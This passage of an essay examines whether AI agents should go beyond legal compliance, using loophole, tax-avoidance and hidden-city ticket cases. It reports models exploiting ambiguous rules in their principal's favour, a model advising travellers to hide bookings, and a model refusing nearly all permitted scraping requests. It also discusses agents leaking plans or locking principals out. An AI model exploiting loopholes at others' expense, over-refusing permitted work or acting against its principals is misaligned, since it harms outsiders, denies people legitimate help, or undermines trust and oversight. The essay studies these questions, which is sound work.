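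Choi and colleagues also tested an ambiguity common in statutes. Suppose a taxpayer pays 30 percent if she "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10 percent otherwise. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30 percent if the rule means (Texas and married) or donated, but 10 percent if it means Texas and (married or donated). The researchers then swapped the two rates. A model that reads the rule consistently would arrive at the higher rate in one version and the lower rate in the other. A model that exploits the ambiguity would change its reading to get the lower rate in both.

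The stronger models tended to change their reading in their principal's favour, though even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most, was far from doing it every time. The tax results are hard to interpret because many models thought that the government would prefer people to pay less. A card game with the same kind of ambiguous rule avoids this problem, because the models knew that their opponent wanted them to score fewer points. The three commercial models ranked in the same order in the game. Several reasoning models showed little sign of exploiting loopholes, so greater ability does not inevitably lead to it.

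Lawyers routinely argue for readings of the law that suit their clients, and an opposing lawyer and a judge keep them in check. An agent filling in a tax return has no opponent. If it chooses whichever reading costs its principal less, a duty to obey the law restrains it much less than it seems to.

### Purpose, anti-avoidance rules and broad standards

Courts have long dealt with loopholes. In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted valuable shares held by a company she owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it three days later, taking the shares. She claimed that this was a corporate reorganisation, which was taxed more lightly, and every step fitted the tax statute's definition.

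Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, ruled against her in 1934. He accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low. But he thought the legislators had meant to help businesses that were really reorganising, and the second company had never done any business. The Supreme Court agreed the next year. On this reading, which looks to the law's purpose, splitting the factory in case C might also fail if the two companies existed only on paper.

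Some countries have written similar reasoning into their tax statutes. A general anti-avoidance rule lets officials cancel the benefit of a scheme that satisfies the detailed rules but abuses them. Britain's version, from 2013, covers tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Its drafters did not need to predict particular schemes, so it can apply to one that an agent has just invented. A broad standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, has the same advantage.

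These rules still work only if somebody examines the scheme. Suppose the 100,000 small firms face an anti-avoidance rule under which any firm that officials catch must repay the $5,000 and a penalty of $3,000. If officials examine one return in 50, each firm expects to lose $160, so using the gap still gains it $4,840 on average. If fear of being caught were the only deterrent, officials would have to examine about 62 percent of the returns. One court ruling could settle thousands of identical schemes, but agents can easily vary a scheme, and a judge may have to decide whether each variation is different enough to be lawful.

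Once an anti-avoidance rule exists, claiming the $5,000 is no longer lawful, so an agent that sincerely obeys the law would not claim it, even without the threat of an audit. Where no such rule exists, a developer could seek similar protection by training agents to respect a law's purpose, but that would go beyond the legal minimum.

The uncertainty of broad rules also costs honest firms money. A firm that wants to move a factory or reorganise its subsidiaries may pay for advice it should not have needed, or abandon a useful plan. Broad rules are even harder to justify when the penalty is prison.

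### Using the same models to test laws

Governments can look for loopholes too. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators run the same kind of training on a draft rule before it takes effect and have experts check what the model finds. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype that exposes avoidance schemes by using a planning program to search a formal version of the rules. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing laws as well as new drafts.

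These tools are still fairly primitive. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find a contradiction in the American tax code. It did so with only one of three prompting methods, and became more reliable when the prompt led it through the reasoning in steps. Governments have been quicker to use AI for writing laws. Kolt reports that a Brazilian municipality used it to draft legislation in 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do the same nationally. A model may miss mistakes in a law it wrote, so a government would be wise to have a different model look for gaps.

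Regulators have some advantages over those who exploit loopholes. They can test a draft for months before anyone else can exploit it, and one amendment binds everybody. A tax authority also sees every return, so it may notice if thousands of firms suddenly start claiming an obscure credit. Even imperfect testing is worthwhile. If a new tax act contains 50 gaps that would each cost $500 million a year, and testing removes 45 of them, the annual loss falls from $25 billion to $2.5 billion.

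An agent can use a loophole the day it finds one, while an amendment to close it has to pass through a legislature. That delay does more harm now because more firms can exploit the loophole in the meantime. Most of the law is also already in force, so nobody can test it for loopholes before publication. Even when legislators know about a loophole, they may not close it. Members of Congress already know how drug companies extend their protection from competition, and have drafted bills to stop it. A better tool for finding loopholes would add little there, because the obstacle is getting the bills passed, and companies that profit from a loophole can lobby to keep it open.

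Cheap search probably helps the users of loopholes more than regulators as long as legislatures take months or years to amend a statute. Regulators are better placed in tax systems with a strong anti-avoidance rule and enough staff to apply it. They are worst placed with detailed regulations like the filter rule, which have many thresholds, no general provision against abuse, and few officials monitoring compliance. Premise 4, that law keeps harm to outsiders within acceptable bounds, is weakest for such regulations, because the expense of hiring lawyers to find loopholes was part of what made them work.

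### Hidden-city tickets

Some loopholes look fairly innocent. An airline charges $400 to fly to its hub, where it has little competition, but only $250 to fly through the hub to a smaller city that rival airlines also serve. In hidden-city ticketing, a traveller who wants to go to the hub buys the $250 ticket and leaves the airport there.

Airline tickets were another of Liu and colleagues' historical systems. The simulated traveller earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving, and the airline could punish violations by confiscating frequent-flyer miles. The model recommended hidden-city tickets. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, since checked bags go on to the final city, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to unusual bookings. This single plan matched nine of the ten changes in the answer key.

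If the airline's conditions forbid skipping a flight, the traveller breaks a contract, and an agent that takes contracts seriously should not book the ticket without at least warning her. If the conditions don't forbid it, she has used a loophole, and it is hard to see whom she has wronged. She paid for two flights and took one. The airline earns less than it hoped, but its higher fare reflected weak competition, and no one's health or safety depended on that fare. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Langenbucher, 2021) describes two views of arbitrage, one that treats it as a form of competition and one that treats it as unwanted. The first view seems reasonable here. Other passengers may have the strongest complaint, if the second flight leaves late because the crew is waiting for her.

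Cheap agents would change the effects of this loophole. Suppose 200 people a day fly to the hub for $400 each, and 100 fly through it to a smaller city for $250 each. The airline earns $105,000 a day. If agents book all 300 on the $250 ticket, revenue falls to $75,000. The airline could recover the loss by charging everyone $350. Passengers to the hub would then pay $50 less, and passengers to the smaller city would pay $100 more.

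The passengers who fly on would have some reason to be annoyed. But they had no obvious right to a fare that other passengers helped to pay for, and some people would think the single price fairer. The family near the divided factory has a much stronger complaint, because regulators wrote the filter rule to protect people like them. An agent that refused every loophole would protect that family, but it would also make travellers pay $150 extra to preserve an airline's pricing scheme.

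## Standards that could be added to the legal minimum

Anyone who thinks AI agents owe third parties more than obedience to the law needs a standard that would stop the factory's split without protecting an airline's fares or forbidding the wholesaler from competing. Law, business ethics and the professions offer five candidates: the purpose of the law, Joseph Heath's market failures approach, reasonable care, professional norms and ethical custom.

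### The purpose of the law

The smallest addition is a duty to obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter, which would bar an agent from using loopholes when the lawmakers' purpose is clear.

Lawyers and judges already have duties of this kind. Kolt and colleagues mention the American Bar Association's ban on frivolous or abusive claims, and a principle that judges should not read statutes absurdly. For the latter, they cite an 1868 US Supreme Court case in which prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a postman for murder. The Court ruled that the sheriff had not broken the law. Reading a law in light of its purpose can therefore make it more lenient as well as stricter.

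The main objection is that many laws are compromises with no single purpose. The regulators who wrote the filter rule in case C wanted cleaner air, but they also wanted to spare small plants the expense of a filter. An agent that cared only about clean air would fit a filter to a plant emitting 60 tonnes, even though the regulators deliberately exempted it.

The reply is that an exemption has a purpose too. If regulators exempted small plants because a filter costs too much for the little pollution it would remove, they did not mean to exempt a 120-tonne site divided into small plants on paper. Where the records don't show what the lawmakers wanted, the agent can follow the wording. But this standard can't help when no relevant rule exists, as with the agent that booked all the driving-test slots.

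### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath starts from why firms are allowed to seek profit. Under certain conditions, competition between self-interested buyers and sellers leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Among these conditions, no seller can have power over prices, buyers must know what they are getting, and outsiders must not suffer uncompensated harm such as pollution. When a condition does not hold, economists call this a market failure.

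Heath thinks the pursuit of profit is justified because it helps markets reach efficient outcomes. On this view, firms may not profit by creating or exploiting market failures, even where the law allows it. *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book of the same name, lists some of his more specific rules: firms should minimise negative externalities, reduce gaps in information, put up no barriers to new competitors, and not oppose regulation that would correct a market's faults. The last rule would forbid the $2 million campaign against a safety rule that protects a company's neighbours.

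Heath compares these duties to sportsmanship. A football player doesn't have to consider how he would feel if the other team scored, and a petrol station owner doesn't have to consider how she would feel if the station across the street cut its prices. But neither may cheat or game the rules. The approach can therefore readily explain why the wholesaler may take a rival's customers while the factory may not pass its costs to the neighbours.

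Moriarty, another philosopher, objects that the approach does not tell real businesspeople what to do. Real markets never meet all the conditions, and correcting one failure can make matters worse while another remains. Suppose a region's only cement maker charges $120 a tonne. Each tonne costs $100 to make, and making it creates dust that does $20 of harm to the neighbours. If the company gave up its market power and charged $100, builders would buy extra cement that they valued at, say, $110 a tonne but that cost society $120. An agent would have to know the size of both failures to see that it should keep the price at $120.

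Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, add that even perfect markets allow severe harm. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Shoppers come to prefer blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves, although no market has failed. Heath answers that competition as a whole does enough good to outweigh such harm. Endörfer and Larue reply that the change in their example only moves the economy from one efficient outcome to another, so efficiency can't justify what happens to Ann. Even so, it would be odd to blame the shoppers or the grower of blue apples. Public support for people who lose their livelihoods seems a better remedy than a duty to keep buying red apples.

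Endörfer and Larue propose a revised standard under which people may make any deal that benefits both sides, as long as they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This standard is much easier for an agent to apply, because the agent has to foresee significant harm but doesn't have to work out what an efficient market would look like.

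### Reasonable care and the moral minimum

A duty not to cause serious harm also has its own source. In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann considered how a university should respond to the conduct of companies whose shares it owns. Peat (1973), in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, explains that the book grew out of a Yale seminar after student protests over issues such as apartheid and weapons manufacturing.

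The book's central idea is a "moral minimum", which requires companies to avoid and correct social injury that they cause. Social injury is harm to consumers, employees or other people, particularly from activities that violate "or frustrate the enforcement of" laws protecting health, safety or basic freedoms. Under this standard, companies have no duty to cure society's other problems. Mundheim, in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, gives the example of a company that expands a plant. It may have to limit the resulting disruption, but it need not improve conditions that would have existed anyway.

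Adapted to AI, the standard would require an agent to take reasonable care not to seriously harm anyone's health, safety or basic freedoms, whether or not the law forbids the act. The agent would weigh the risk of harm against the burden of avoiding it, much as in negligence law, but the duty would also apply where the threat of liability fails to deter harm.

Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. Hsieh (2017) argues in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society* that basic principles of ordinary morality, such as a duty not to harm, are an adequate basis for managers' responsibilities. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as quoted in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2015), companies should obey all applicable laws and also avoid infringing human rights. Part of the standard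 therefore has public backing that no developer's own ethics could have.

Mundheim's objection concerns who should decide. In one of the book's hypothetical cases, a company discharges waste into rivers. It appears to comply with the law, but the law is inadequate, and doing more would require massive spending. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann still call the discharge a social injury. Mundheim points out that if the whole industry paid to clean up, customers might switch to a substitute that pollutes in another way, or workers might lose their jobs. He considers whether business people should make only business judgments and leave social ones to politics.

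Society has too many problems, of too many kinds, for government to regulate them all, and business interests may have disproportionate influence over the regulators. If a problem becomes important enough, the political process can take the decision away from companies.

Mundheim also worries that the idea could expand without limit. The book treats an inflationary price rise as a possible social injury, and he asks whether a cosmetics company might then be guilty of diverting resources from necessities to frivolities. Restricting the duty to serious harm to health, safety and basic freedoms avoids this problem, but it also leaves out the drivers in case B, who pay about $8 more for 40 litres of petrol.

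### Professional norms and the lawyers' debate

An agent that does the work of a profession could follow the norms its members generally accept, including those that courts don't enforce. An agent that keeps accounts would behave as a conscientious accountant does, and one that tests computer security would get the owner's permission first. These norms are public, and practitioners have usually tested them for decades. OpenAI's latest Model Spec mentions professional norms.

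Lawyers have long disagreed about how far to press a client's lawful advantage. Suppose a man borrowed $5,000 from a former employee and never repaid it. He admits the debt and can afford to pay, but the deadline for suing him has passed. His lawyer can defeat the claim by pointing to the date. In 1836 the American lawyer David Hoffman resolved never to use this defence against an honest debt. Most lawyers today would use it if the client insisted.

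The law professor Stephen Pepper defended the modern practice in 1986. Legislators set the deadline, and people often can't use their legal rights without a lawyer. If lawyers refused lawful help whenever their consciences objected, a client's rights would depend on which lawyer he found. Another law professor, William Simon, replied in 1988 that lawyers should do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in the particular case. He would let a lawyer consider whether the deadline was serving its purpose, which is mainly to protect people from old claims they can no longer disprove. The borrower doesn't need that protection because he admits the debt.

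Pepper's argument is stronger when the lawyer is an AI agent because, as with the eviction notices, one developer's scruples would affect every client who relied on its model, including many who could not afford a human lawyer. Another defence of aggressive lawyering is that an opposing lawyer and a judge keep it in check. This defence does not apply well to AI agents. When the agent in case C files its papers with a pollution regulator, for example, nobody there represents the neighbours.

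Case C also shows the main weakness of this standard, which is that an agent may be doing the work of several professions at once. Splitting a company is a lawyer's job, and many lawyers would do it. Managing emissions is an engineer's job, and American engineers' codes put public health and safety first. The agent could follow whichever norm better protects people's health, but then it would be choosing by a principle of avoiding harm, not by a professional standard. Setting petrol prices has no comparable professional code.

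### Ethical custom

Friedman's phrase "ethical custom" suggests a simpler standard. An agent would have to avoid conduct that people in the relevant trade or community generally regard as wrong, even if it is lawful.

Custom can cover some new practices by analogy. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to hold places in a queue for people who may never turn up, and an agent could apply the same rule to booking driving-test slots without needing a theory of markets or harm.

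Customs can also be unjust. In February 1960, as Peat recounts, four black students asked for service at a Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, where the custom was to refuse them. The store ended segregation that July, after protests that had spread to other shops. A trade's customs may also benefit the trade but harm the public, for instance if wholesalers consider it bad manners to approach one another's customers. A defender of custom can answer that it should only add protections for outsiders and never excuse harming them. That would rule out the lunch counter's custom but not the wholesalers', which protects a rival wholesaler, who is also an outsider. The agent would still have to recognise that this custom protects firms from fair competition.

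### How the standards decide the four cases

The table applies the five standards to the cases, with the legal minimum for comparison.

| Standard | A: winning a rival's customers | B: matching prices so that nobody cuts them | C: splitting the plant on paper | D: using the stray password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed by the letter | Forbidden if judged as a person's act |
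| Purpose of the law | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Market failures approach | Allowed | Forbidden, but the right price is hard to find | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reasonable care | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the fumes seriously threaten health | Depends on the likely damage |
| Professional norms | Allowed | No settled norm | Lawyers' and engineers' norms conflict | Forbidden |
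| Ethical custom | Allowed in most trades | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |

The agents in case B defeat the purpose of competition law, which is to give buyers the benefit of competition, but courts knowingly left silent coordination legal. Heath's approach is stricter because a later version of it requires firms with power over prices to use restraint. In case D, hacking laws exist to keep strangers out of other people's computers, and that purpose applies even when the intruder has no mind. Heath would reach the same verdict because markets depend on secure property. A duty to avoid serious harm gives a weaker answer, since copying a shipping schedule may do the supplier little damage.

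Heath's approach is the hardest to apply, as the cement example shows. Custom and professional norms are quick to apply in familiar situations but conflict in others. The purpose of a law is often easier to establish than critics of this standard suggest, because legislators and regulators tend to explain their reasons. Reasonable care is easy to apply when an agent knows a process makes people ill, but much harder when the risk is small or uncertain.

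The purpose standard depends little on people's moral opinions, because those who disagree about how much pollution to allow can still agree on what a filter rule was meant to do. Hardly anyone objects to a duty not to make strangers seriously ill. Heath hoped that efficiency would be uncontroversial too, because improving it can benefit everyone. But people who care more about fairness than efficiency may reject the priority he gives it, and Endörfer and Larue's example of Ann shows why. A standard based on custom is acceptable mainly to people who already share that custom.

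The purpose standard is also the only one that directly distinguishes harm lawmakers meant to permit from harm they overlooked. Reasonable care alone would forbid an agent from helping to sell cigarettes, so it needs an exception for harms that a legitimate legislature has considered and accepted. The problem with Heath's approach in case B is that it requires a firm to correct a failure that courts chose to leave alone.

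Combining the purpose standard with reasonable care, with that exception, would forbid the conduct in cases C and D, allow case A, and leave case B mostly to lawmakers. The combination is weakest against new practices that spread small losses over many people, such as hoarding test slots, which custom handles better.

### What the extra duties would cost

An agent that looks out for lawful harm will sometimes see it where there is none. Suppose one lawful task in 1,000 would seriously harm outsiders, and an agent correctly refuses 90 percent of these tasks but wrongly refuses 2 percent of the others. In 100,000 tasks, it would refuse 90 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 mistaken refusals for every harm it avoided. Real agents can do worse when they react to the wording of a request. In the scraping tests described earlier, Claude refused nearly all the permitted requests once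 the prompt told it to ignore the rules.

Some refusals will also reflect a developer's own values. *The Ethical Investor* offers a partial remedy by advising a university not to find social injury where opinion in its community is badly divided. In another of its hypothetical cases, a company supplies computers for installing missile launchers in Egypt, and the book finds no social injury because it would be too hard to establish what the university's members thought. A developer could likewise restrict its agents' extra duties to harms that people of very different views would condemn. It would have to consult the public, though, because its employees are no more representative of society than a university's professors and students.

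Scruples can also put a firm at a disadvantage. If one developer's agent refuses to split the factory and another's does it for $50, the manufacturer will switch, and the neighbours will breathe the same fumes. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann considered this problem in the case of the company that polluted rivers. They expected it to lead an industry-wide effort, but not to ruin itself by paying for a clean-up that its competitors avoided. Peat agrees that a firm in such an industry is at fault if it does not press for common action. For AI developers, that would mean supporting a shared standard or a law that binds them all.

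The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Kolt and colleagues suggest that building agents to obey the law could be a "subsidy" as well as a tax, because it reduces the risk of liability and makes agents more valuable in fields such as medicine and finance. A duty to respect a law's purpose may also benefit firms, because a court could later rule against a scheme that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. Duties that no court will enforce are less likely to benefit firms in this way.

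Obedience itself can also cause harm. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote many laws expecting only partial enforcement. Suppose a city fines residents $50 for leaving a bin on the pavement after 8 a.m., and inspectors notice one offence in 100. A household that leaves its bin out late 20 times a year pays $10 a year on average. If the city used an agent with access to street cameras to catch every offence, the household would pay $1,000 under the same law. Perfect compliance can also be dangerous, for instance if a self-driving car refuses to speed in a medical emergency.

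An agent that respects the purpose of a law can avoid some of these results, and legal defences such as necessity excuse some violations. Protest is a harder case, because police often arrested people for trespass at sit-ins like the one in Greensboro, and an agent that treated every law as absolute would have refused to help organise one. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable, and worry about AI systems that never resist the law. They also warn that agents that choose which laws to follow could undermine the law's equal application. A cautious compromise would require strict obedience to laws against serious wrongs, and let the principal decide about minor infractions after a warning.

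### Asking, warning and declining

Refusal is usually not an agent's best response when a lawful act seems wrong. If the agent above had instead asked a question each time it had doubts, each of its 1,998 mistakes would have taken a minute or two of its principals' time.

Asking makes sense when an agent doesn't know enough to decide. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires agents to ask their principals for clarification. An agent drafting redundancy notices could ask what will happen to the rest of the business. An agent that changes petrol prices every few minutes can't ask each time, but it could ask at the start whether its principal wants it to punish rivals for cutting their prices. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that future agents will be able to consult lawyers in hard cases.

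A warning is appropriate when the agent knows something that the principal may not. In case C, the agent could mention the fumes and also tell the manufacturer that a court might treat the two companies as one. It can do this without moralizing about clean air, and the legal risk may persuade even a manufacturer who doesn't care about the neighbours.

If the manufacturer still wants the split, the agent can decline that step and do the rest of the job, perhaps by looking for a cleaner fuel or a cheaper filter, but it has to say openly what it left out. An agent that deliberately files a defective form, or pretends it found no way to avoid the filter, deceives its principal and may cause harm that nobody can trace.

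Refusing the whole task makes sense when no harmless part is worth doing, such as when a firm asks only for the cheapest lawful place to dump a solvent that the agent knows will make people ill. An agent that has already started a task should also choose a safe time to stop. If it runs a chemical plant's valves, for example, it should hand over control safely first, because stopping halfway could injure someone.

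The right response depends on how serious the harm is, how sure the agent can be of it, and whether lawmakers have already accepted that harm. The more disruptive the response, the stronger the evidence should be. If asked to work on a tobacco company's business plan, the agent should simply do the work.

### Why declining does not license acting against the principal

Someone might argue that if an agent owes it to the neighbours to refuse to split the factory, it also owes them protection. After refusing, it could email the regulator, leak the plan to a newspaper or lock the manufacturer out of its own files.

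The moral minimum forbids causing harm but does not require preventing harm by others. *The Ethical Investor* does recognise a duty to help in some situations, under what it calls the Kew Gardens principle, named after the part of New York where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964, reportedly while neighbours failed to help. The duty depends on how badly someone needs help, how close the potential helper is, what the helper can do, and whether anyone else is likely to act. Peat considers the principle a major weakness of the book because he thinks it amounts to a demand to do whatever you can, however futile. An AI agent would have particular trouble with the last condition, because it can seldom tell whether an employee, an inspector or its own developer is already dealing with the problem.

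Mistaken reports would also do far more harm than mistaken refusals. If an agent wrongly refuses a principal, the principal can do the work another way. If the agent in the earlier example had reported its principals instead of refusing them, 1,998 innocent people or firms might have faced an investigation. Outsiders could also exploit an agent that reports, by planting false evidence that its principal was doing something terrible. And principals would stop giving agents the information that agents need to notice harm.

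Human professions make a similar distinction. American lawyers may generally withdraw from a case if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, but they must still keep the client's secrets. They may disclose a secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A developer could adopt an equally narrow exception for its agents if it announced the exception in advance and had people decide each case, as OpenAI does when its staff review a case before referring it to the police. The neighbours in case C can fairly expect the agent not to divide the plant, but they can't expect it to break into the manufacturer's email to find out who did it instead.
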